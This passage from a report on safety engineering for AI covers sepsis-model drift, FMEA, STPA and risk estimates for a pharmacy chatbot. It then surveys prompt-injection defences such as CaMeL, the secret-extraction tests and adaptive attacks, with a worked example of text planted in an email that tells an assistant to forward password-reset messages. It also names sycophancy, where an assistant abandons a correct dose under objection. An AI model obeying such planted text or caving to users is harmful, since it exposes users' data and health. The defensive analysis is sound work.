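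Tuttle and colleagues found a larger gap than other researchers have. Wong and colleagues' per-prediction AUCs were 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both groups tested locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, which excluded sepsis that began earlier. Their 0.62 is therefore not a general estimate, but the difference is in the same direction in all three studies.

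The right measure depends on how staff will use the score. The per-patient figures are closer to their experience if they use it once to put a patient on a watch list, and the per-prediction figures are closer if every high score interrupts a nurse. Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the model with the silencing rule it intends to use.

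### How validated systems decline

A model can pass a careful local test and still get worse in the same hospital. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their purpose. It measured the AUC and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, predicted risks of 5% and 80% would correspond to real risks of about 11% and 73%.

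| System | AUC: before use | AUC: first 6 months | AUC: later | Slope: before use | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

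Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before the AUC does. The first two systems support this well, since their calibration slopes fell clearly in the first six months while their AUCs barely moved. The scan system fits less well because its AUC also fell early.

The likely causes were missing and late data, which were strongly associated with the decline, while changes in patients' demographics had almost no association with it. In the first two systems, the model increasingly ran before recent vital signs, laboratory results or nurses' notes had arrived. Suppose a missing lactate result used to mean that no doctor was worried. If the laboratory becomes slower, a missing result may only mean that the result is late. This is concept shift, because the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed even though the patients are the same. A team that compared only age,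 sex and diagnoses would not detect it.

The evidence comes from one organisation, and some other factor may have caused both the missing data and the poor calibration. Kopanitsa also excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds, so the four systems studied may have declined more than well-maintained systems do. Successful alerts could also have contributed to the apparent decline, because if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over almost six months in a model whose scores clinicians never saw, but the only measures they tracked over time were of ranking, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that these can be slow to show a decline.

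### A silent trial before switch-on

Dutta and colleagues' study is a good example of a local trial. Mass General Brigham, which runs nine acute hospitals, trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own past visits. The model then scored patients in 198,494 later visits, but clinicians did not see the scores. The results answer most of the questions a hospital should ask:

| What to measure | Result |
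|---|---|
| How common sepsis is under each definition in use | 1.2% to 2.9% of visits |
| AUC under each definition | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Cases caught at a proposed threshold | 82% |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 11% |
| Visits with an alert at that threshold | 21% |
| Typical warning time before sepsis | 3.4 hours |
| AUC per prediction in different units | 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards, 0.76 in intensive care |
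| AUC using only scores from before the first lactate order | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell substantially, from 0.89 to 0.75, for scores from before the first lactate order. The researchers' statement that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis holds only for scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics. A hospital should separately test each sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, as the researchers did.

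Turning percentages into workload makes the decision easier. At this threshold, an emergency department with 200 visits a day would have alerts for about 42 patients. About five of them would have sepsis, and staff would have to check the other 37 too. The trial should also record how many inputs are missing or late, because Kopanitsa's results suggest that these are an early sign of trouble.

The trial takes longer if the outcome is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²). That takes about 3,700 patients if 10% have the disease and 18,500 if 2% do. The hospital needs the same number of cases for each patient group or type of unit it wants to judge separately.

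A silent trial can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. Clinicians may ignore the alerts or already know what the alerts report. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study in which patients' outcomes may have improved after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. But the study identified cases from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among identified cases even if no more patients survive. A trial that randomly assigned wards to use the alert or not would provide much better evidence.

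Switching the alert on also changes the data. In Wong and colleagues' study, clinicians could see the alerts, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether they ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition, and the alert would then be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had used version 1 before and had no period without alerts for comparison. A silent trial avoids this problem but does not show how staff respond to the alerts.

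The missing response matters even more for a chatbot. The pharmacy chain could run its assistant on real questions from a new region and have pharmacists grade the answers before any customer sees one. This would reveal unfamiliar brand names and mixed languages, but only in the first message of each conversation. Because customers can't object to a correct answer they haven't seen, the chain would still need its separate test for sycophancy, with objections worded as customers in that region would word them.

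## Tracing the routes from weakness to harm

After listing the weaknesses and describing the setting, a team still has to work out which combinations could injure someone, and how often. Engineers have procedures for this. The team can start from each thing the system does and ask how it could go wrong, or start from the losses it wants to prevent and ask how people and machines could lose control and let them happen. It can also multiply probabilities to estimate the number of injuries. For the pharmacy assistant, these approaches reveal different problems.

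### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works through a system task by task. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) note in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The team lists what the system has to do and the ways it could fail at each task. For each failure it writes down the effect, the cause and the means of noticing it, and gives three scores from 1 to 10:

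- severity: how bad the effect would be
- occurrence: how often the failure is likely to happen
- detection: how hard it is to notice the failure before it does damage

The team multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first. A detection score of 10 therefore has to mean that people will almost never catch the failure. Teams can easily get this scale backwards. Rismani and colleagues, for example, give a 10 to the failures that people are most likely to detect, which would move easily caught failures to the top of the list.

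The pharmacy chain's table might begin like this, with invented scores:

| Task | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dose of a blood thinner | Gives the standard dose to a customer whose kidney disease calls for a lower one | Bleeding, possibly fatal | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Explain how to take a tablet | Says to take it with food when that makes no difference | A small nuisance | 3 | 7 | 9 | 189 |
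| Keep to a correct answer | Gives it up when the customer objects | A wrong dose, usually of a mild medicine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| Decline questions about children's doses | Refuses an adult who asks about "baby aspirin" | A wasted visit to the website | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

The first two failures both score 189, although one could kill a customer and the other would annoy them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores rank failures without measuring the gaps between them, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. In the hospitals they studied, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and a 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 8 to 9 therefore made a failure eight or nine times as frequent but raised the product by only an eighth.

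The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, so ties between very different failures are common. A one-point increase in severity can also change the product by very different amounts. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If occurrence is 3 and detection is 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, though that step may be the difference between a serious injury and a death. A team can avoid the worst results by first reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

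More basically, the list may omit failures that actually happen. Two teams from the same English hospital trust had each applied FMEA to two intravenous antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over about three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that the teams had not listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

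The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This gap is hard to interpret because hospital staff don't report every mistake. But underreporting can't explain why the teams missed omitted doses, since the trust had reports of them in its database. The pharmacy chain should read its complaints and phone records before it starts scoring.

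### Can a hardware method work for AI?

Khlaaf's more fundamental objection is that FMEA suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of its design, not wear, and the same conditions will make it fail again. The assistant's failures are similar. If it knows nothing about a new medicine, it may get nearly every question about that medicine wrong, so the overall failure rate depends on how many customers ask about it. The occurrence score could go from 2 to 8 in the week the medicine goes on sale, without any change to the assistant.

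Khlaaf also points out that FMEA concentrates on defects in single components, so it misses harm that emerges when components interact. Engineers also can't find all of a machine-learning model's failures by studying its design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. She would keep FMEA for hardware components, within a broader analysis of the whole system.

Other engineers prefer to adapt the method. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, present an "AI-FMEA" with 12 failure modes, including hallucination, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and unsafe actions by AI agents. For each one they list typical causes, warning signs and controls, but they don't use scores from 1 to 10. Besides the model, they consider how a system checks its work, the actions it takes, and the organisation or network of agents around it. In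 one of their examples, no single part seems to have failed, but a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

This version addresses much of Khlaaf's objection. Most of the causes in the table are systematic, such as a change in the documents a model searches, and leaving out the scores removes the faulty multiplication. But a ready-made table mainly leads a team to failures that somebody has already named, and does little to show how the parts of a particular product might interact. None of the paper's case studies tests whether teams find more failures with the table.

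### System-theoretic process analysis

Khlaaf mentions system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as the alternative for harm that emerges from interactions. Its creator, the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as a loss of control over a whole system, including its people and organisations. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method for AI in a four-step guideline called PHASE.

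**Losses and hazards.** The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. PHASE suggests four to six, and ten at most. The pharmacy's list might contain injury or death, exposure of customers' health details, wasted time, and damage to the chain's reputation. PHASE deliberately includes losses such as privacy, which older uses of STPA often left out. The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as "a customer with an emergency waits for the chat instead of calling an ambulance". It also draws a boundary around what it can influence. The chain controls the assistant's instructions and the pharmacists' phone hours, but not how the supplier trains the model.

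**Control structure.** Next the team draws a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. For the pharmacy, the diagram amounts to this:

| Controller | What it directs | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The model | Releases a new version | Its own tests; nothing from the pharmacy |
| Product team | The assistant | Writes its instructions and accepts new versions | Test results and customers' ratings |
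| Assistant | The customer | States a dose, declines, or refers the customer to a person | Only what the customer types |
| Pharmacist on the phone | The customer | Gives advice | The customer's account of the chat |

The gaps in the last column are easy to overlook without such a table. Customers rate an answer before they take the tablet, so the product team never learns whether the dose hurt them. The pharmacist can't see what the assistant told the customer.

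A system's place in this structure depends on the rules around it. One PHASE case study concerns an alarm for infection in premature babies. The alarm only informs doctors if they are free to ignore it, but in effect directs them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Similarly, the pharmacy assistant only advises most customers, but it would direct the care of thirty residents if a care-home manager told staff to follow its answers.

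**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each control action and asks how it could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for the assistant's referral of a customer to the emergency number:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it | A customer asks whether chest pain is a side effect, and the assistant only lists side effects |
| The assistant gives it wrongly | It sends people with mild rashes to the emergency number so often that customers learn to ignore it |
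| It comes too early or too late | The assistant asks five questions about the customer's medicines first |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The customer replies "it's probably nothing", and the assistant withdraws the advice |

The last example is sycophancy in an emergency. A full entry states the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard, so that a tester can reproduce it.

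**Causes.** Finally, the team looks for possible reasons for each unsafe action. A team using PHASE is expected to find two to five per action. The assistant may have treated the message about chest pain as a routine question. The product team may have told it to refer fewer people after complaints about needless warnings. Nobody may be reviewing conversations for missed emergencies. Or the AI company may have released a new version that refers customers less often. Rismani and colleagues consider this last type of cause, in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards, particular to AI. Each cause suggests a requirement, such as repeating the chest-pain test before accepting a new version.

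An FMEA might also list "fails to refer an emergency", but analysts could easily examine only the model. STPA requires them to examine the product team's instructions and the missing reviews too.

#### The PHASE case studies

Besides the infection alarm, Rismani and colleagues analysed an insulin pump that learns how much each patient needs, and image generators that film-makers use for storyboards. They divided each case into three parts, and for the image generators they found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing training data, 16 in combining several models into one product, and 9 in the artists' work. Many of these arose between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethics and safety might send their requirements too late for the product team to use them before launch, a cause that testing the finished model would not reveal.

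The analysis of the pump in operation found 17 unsafe control actions, all concerning doses, timing or faulty readings. None involved the social harms that PHASE was partly designed to reveal. That seems reasonable for a machine that adjusts insulin without human help, and suggests that the guideline doesn't make analysts include such harms in every analysis.

STPA takes time. The lead author spent 30 to 36 hours on the image-generator case, or 10 to 12 hours on each part, after conducting eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A beginner would probably need longer. STPA also does not estimate likelihood, so its results are unranked, and a team with 47 unsafe control actions still has to decide which to deal with first.

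One person led all three analyses, and another analyst could have drawn different boundaries and found different problems. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. No second group analysed these systems with another method, so the case studies show that STPA can produce plausible hazards for AI, but not that it finds more than a good brainstorming session would.

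### The probability chain

A team can estimate how many injuries a particular route will cause by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. An annex to ISO 21448 does this for cars, starting from the hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, add the triggering condition at the start. For a single route, their calculation is:

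P(harm) = P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(exposure | trigger, behaviour) × P(harm | trigger, behaviour, exposure)

Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Exposure means that somebody is in a situation where the hazard can hurt them. Suppose the pharmacy assistant receives a million questions a month:

| Step | In the pharmacy | Share | Number a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The question concerns a dose that the assistant knows poorly | 2% | 20,000 |
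| Hazardous behaviour | The assistant answers wrongly | 5% | 1,000 |
| Exposure | The customer acts on the answer without checking it | 10% | 100 |
| Harm | The customer is injured | 5% | 5 |

The expected result is five injuries a month, from an assistant that answers 95% of even these difficult questions correctly.

#### Working backwards to a test

ISO's example works backwards from a tolerable rate of harm to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. Suppose the pharmacy chain accepted at most one injury a month by this route. With the other figures unchanged, the assistant could get at most 1% of the poorly known doses wrong, instead of 5%. By the earlier rule for clean test results, 300 independent questions without an error would support a rate of 1% or less with 95% confidence. To test the injury rate directly, the chain would have to follow up three million questions and find no injuries.

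*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, by Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), explains the standard's version for automatic emergency braking. A car with this system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. In the example, unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If human drivers caused one such collision per million kilometres, test cars would have to cover three million kilometres without braking unnecessarily. The limit is cautious because most unnecessary braking doesn't cause a collision.

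The same method is impractical for more highly automated cars because it requires too much driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the required distance and concluded that none could fully replace tests on real roads. The pharmacy's shortcut has a similar weakness because the 300 questions measure only how often the assistant is wrong. The conclusion about injuries is therefore no better than the estimates for the remaining steps.

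#### Uncertain factors

The chain can count difficult questions in its logs and measure wrong answers with a stress test. It knows much less about what customers do next. Suppose the share who act without checking could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, and the share of those who are injured anywhere from 1.5% to 15%. Each factor is uncertain tenfold, and together they make the result uncertain a hundredfold:

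- lowest: 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.015 = 0.45 injuries a month
- highest: 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 45 injuries a month

Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and values near the middle are more likely, the combined 90% range is roughly 1 to 23 injuries a month. That range is still too wide to decide whether the assistant is safe enough, which a single figure of "five injuries a month" would not show.

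The calculation also shows that measuring the share of customers who act on an answer without checking it would help most. If the chain asked 400 customers what they did after reading an answer and 40 said they had acted without checking, the share would be about 7% to 13%. The full range for injuries would then shrink to between 1 and 20 a month.

#### Steps that depend on each other

Even accurate averages can give the wrong result. Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's example for leaving out some of the conditions in its probabilities. Each step has to be measured among the cases that got through *all* the earlier steps. Suppose pharmacists look at all 1,000 wrong answers and judge that 5% would injure a customer who followed them. Of these answers, 100 contain large errors, which would injure 41% of the people who followed them, and 900 contain small errors, which would injure 1%. If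 customers act on 100 of the 1,000 answers, the number of injuries depends on which ones:

| What customers do | Large errors followed | Small errors followed | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow both kinds equally often | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Large errors look odd, so they check them | 1 | 99 | 1.4 |
| Large errors occur mostly at night, when nobody is available to check them | 30 | 70 | 13 |

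Teams make the same mistake when they add a second model to check the first. If the checker missed 10% of wrong answers in general tests, multiplying the two rates would suggest that it cuts a 5% error rate to 0.5%. But two copies of one model tend to have the same knowledge gaps. If the checker missed 60% of the first model's actual errors, the rate would fall only to 3%. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite research in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

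#### Missing routes

Putze and colleagues also object that ISO's example follows one route, although several can lead to the same injury. They describe a car behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The ice may hit the car because the car was following too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. An estimate has to add up both routes. The pharmacy has more than one route too:

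| Route | Cases a month | Wrong answers | Acted on unchecked | Injured | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses the assistant knows poorly | 20,000 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| All other questions | 980,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 4.9 |
| Customers who object to a correct dose | 10,000 | 9% | 40% | 5% | 18 |

The 9% comes from the chain's fictional test for sycophancy, and the other new figures are assumptions. Customers who object already believe in the wrong dose, so more of them are likely to act on it. In this example, the route the team first examined causes less than a fifth of the injuries. If some injuries belong to more than one route, adding the routes gives an upper limit for the listed routes. The total leaves out unknown hazards, so a team should use STPA, incident records and tests to look for more routes before relying on it.

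#### Factors that move

ISO's example uses road data for the later probabilities, as though they would be the same for any car. Putze and colleagues reply that a system's behaviour can change these probabilities. A car that chooses motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries. Similarly, a more convincing assistant may persuade more customers to skip the check.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people can come to rely on AI faster than its record justifies, because they have many good experiences and rarely see a serious failure. If the pharmacy chain halved the assistant's error rate on difficult doses to 2.5%, but the share of customers who don't check rose from 10% to 20%, the first route would still cause five injuries a month. Kasneci and Kasneci's argument is conceptual and they don't measure how fast reliance grows,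 so the chain would have to repeat its customer survey to measure this among its own customers.

Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet quantify the failures of machine-learning systems as engineers do for industrial control systems. That seems too pessimistic for a narrow question, such as the dose of a known medicine, because a team can measure how often the answer is wrong. Her doubt is better founded for rare failures, new kinds of harm and the behaviour of customers. There, the chain is more useful for showing what the team doesn't know than for producing a total.

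### Use in practice

None of these studies measured whether FMEA, STPA or a probability chain led to fewer injuries. Reports of success often count the potential failures identified instead. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes two hospital units that used FMEA. One listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 unacceptable, and the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The study concludes from these counts that FMEA is highly capable of identifying failures, but they don't show whether patients suffered less harm.

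Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. Those fields also have strict regulators and long experience of investigating accidents, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to any one method. Rismani and colleagues call for research on how well safety engineering methods work for AI. Such research would be slow. Even if the pharmacy chain had five injuries a month and recorded every one, it would need nearly ten months of data both before and after a change to have a good chance of detecting that injuries had fallen by half.

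There is more evidence about what keeps companies from using the methods. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the ethical and social risks of AI at six companies. They explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each and asked how the methods might apply. The participants thought the methods could give their work a useful structure, but these were first impressions, since none of them were experts in safety engineering or had tried the methods on a project. Martelaro and colleagues had earlier been less optimistic, concluding from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis methods could not readily support machine learning.

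The participants' accounts of their own companies are stronger evidence, because they describe direct experience. Product teams earned recognition for launches, and some saw a risk assessment as a delay. One ethics analyst said the work is "not revenue generating". Some companies let teams choose whether to have a review. Assessors often worked outside the product team and could not make the team act on their findings. A better method won't solve that problem, so a team should settle who has to respond to the results, and by what date, before it begins a 30-hour analysis.

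## Designing around a weakness that cannot be removed

Once a team knows how a weakness could injure someone, it has to prevent this or make it less likely. ISO 21448 lists four kinds of measure for cars that also fit other AI systems: modifying the system, restricting its function, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse.

| Measure | In a car | In the pharmacy | When it is suitable |
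|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the system | Fit a radar with a wider view | Give the assistant the official dose table | The team can make the failure much rarer and can test that it has |
| Restrict the function | Switch off the motorway assistant in fog | Decline questions about children's doses | The system can recognise the triggering condition, and people can manage without the function |
| Hand control to a person | Ask the driver to take over | Pass the question to a pharmacist | A competent person is available and has enough time |
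| Address misuse | Check that the driver is watching the road | Ask who will take the medicine before giving a dose | The harm depends on what users do, and the design can change that |

Improving the system usually burdens users the least, so it makes sense to try that first. Restrictions and handovers both depend on the system detecting a situation it can't handle. A handover also needs someone who can respond in time, and a driver who has been reading can't take over in half a second.

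Teams often add a backup, but it helps only if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the main system. Low sun that blinds one camera will also blind a second one beside it, while a radar still works. A second language model often shares the first one's weaknesses, and an attacker can write text that misleads both.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a backup of this kind in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the instructions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program, which used the same model, tried to extract the secrets in rounds of ten messages and rewrote its best attempts after each round. One defence screened incoming messages with fixed rules and then with Gemini 2.5 Pro again. It leaked severely in round 39, sooner than any other defence in the long test. A plain instruction never to reveal credentials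 lasted until round 49. The exact order could be luck, but screening with the model clearly added little protection.

A simple filter did better, using ordinary code to block any reply that contained text from the hidden instructions. The researchers reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they also detected leaks by searching replies for the same text, so a disguised secret would have passed the filter and not been counted. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells tests of such defences.

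### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its view of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

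Language models have no enforced separation between instructions and other text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts which token comes next. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, that sentence can influence the prediction just as the recruiter's instructions do. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give the recruiter priority. Both make the attack less likely to work, but they depend on the model learning to treat the two kinds of text differently, and neither guarantees that it always will.

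David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, unlike SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on their behalf. Developers should assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can, and limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a model. He is wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can always get around by rewording the text. A system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers and can make bank transfers without approval would be hard to justify.

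Attackers now attempt prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them. Public incident databases contain few successful attacks, but Barracuda's finding makes it harder to argue that attackers seldom try.

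### Limiting what planted text can do

The oldest safeguard is least privilege, which means giving a program only the data and tools it needs for its job. David C relays a version for language models from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't search your inbox or send messages in your name, so your assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads the stranger's email.

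Willison also warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one system. An attacker who wants to steal data through planted text needs all three. An ordinary email assistant has them all, since it can search private messages, read strangers' messages and send replies. The developer has to remove at least one during any task, for example by blocking outgoing messages while the assistant summarises new mail. Links and images also count as communication, because loading an image from the web can send data out in the image's address. The rule protects only against data theft, so an assistant that can't send anything may still delete an important email or give its user a false summary.

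Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees. (LLM stands for "large language model".)

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
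|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
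| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Falsify the text that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into, say, a database search | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

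The action selector is the safest against planted text and the least flexible. It would suit a shop's chatbot that only has to direct customers to the right page, but it couldn't summarise an email.

### An email assistant, step by step

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code designs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts: a planning model, a reading model without tools, and software that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool.

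Suppose Maya tells her assistant to send the invoice number from her plumber's latest email to Dana in accounts. Someone has broken into the plumber's account and planted text in that email, telling any AI assistant to forward Maya's password-reset messages to an outside address. An assistant built like CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The planning model reads Maya's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the invoice number and sends it to Dana.
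2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email, which the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model receives the email and a request for the invoice number. The planted text may fool it, but it has no access to Maya's other messages and can't send anything.
4. The software stores the reading model's answer under a label and records that it came from the plumber's email. The planning model can use the label in its program but can't read what is stored there.
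5. Before sending the message, the software checks its rules. Dana's address came from Maya's contacts, so the message may go. If the address had come from the plumber's email, the software would block the message or ask Maya.

The password-reset messages stay where they are, even though the attack fooled one of the models. But the attacker could still make the reading model return a false invoice number or a sentence asking Dana to pay into a new account. Restricting the answer to digits would block the sentence but not the false number.

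Other requests leave more room for harm. If Maya wants a reply based on several private emails, the reading model has to see them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planted text could make the model hide private details in the draft. CaMeL also doesn't protect against false summaries, and its developers showed that information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error.

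The design is least suited to a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because the untrusted text then has to determine the plan. The usual solution is to have Maya approve each action, but people who approve many actions tend to stop reading what they approve.

### The loss of usefulness

A defence should be judged on how much work the assistant still gets done as well as on how many attacks it stops, because blocking every action would stop every attack. Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite results in which the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL also processed and produced nearly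 three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

A loss of seven percentage points may be acceptable for an assistant with access to private email, but other tests found larger losses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more open-ended tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks in both AgentDyn and AgentDojo. With a defence, it usually still completed half in AgentDojo, but every defence caused a sharp drop in AgentDyn, mostly by blocking harmless actions. A team that relies on AgentDojo alone may therefore underestimate the disruption.

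The loss in completed tasks may shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts for CaMeL. The choice of model already makes a large difference. Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules, lowered task completion by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also had to write the rules. The share of successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls.

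### Attackers who adapt

Early tests used a fixed set of attacks, so a defence could score well by recognising their wording. Real attackers can change the text until something works. Ma and colleagues imitated this with a language model that revised each attack up to six times, knowing only whether earlier versions had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful attacks rose for most defences that had looked strong:

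| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the assistant's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DRIFT's rate more than doubled but stayed low. DRIFT uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to word the instruction in a way that misleads the model. CaMeL doesn't use a model this way, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as CaMeL's rules are correct.

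Vague requests made attacks much easier. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user let outside text, such as a to-do list on a website, decide what the assistant should do, compared with 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything. When the user has asked the assistant to follow a list, an attacker only has to add an item, which doesn't look like an attack. An email assistant could reduce this risk by asking Maya what she wants done before it opens the plumber's message.

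There is less evidence on how well defences outside the model withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues, who develop security tools of this type, wrote an attack aimed at the model that sets Progent's rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They acknowledge that disguising the instructions probably made them less persuasive to the assistant, so the lower rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

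#### How far the models have improved

Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder reports that in tests by Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 5, attacks on the model failed in all 129 scenarios in which it controlled a web browser. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

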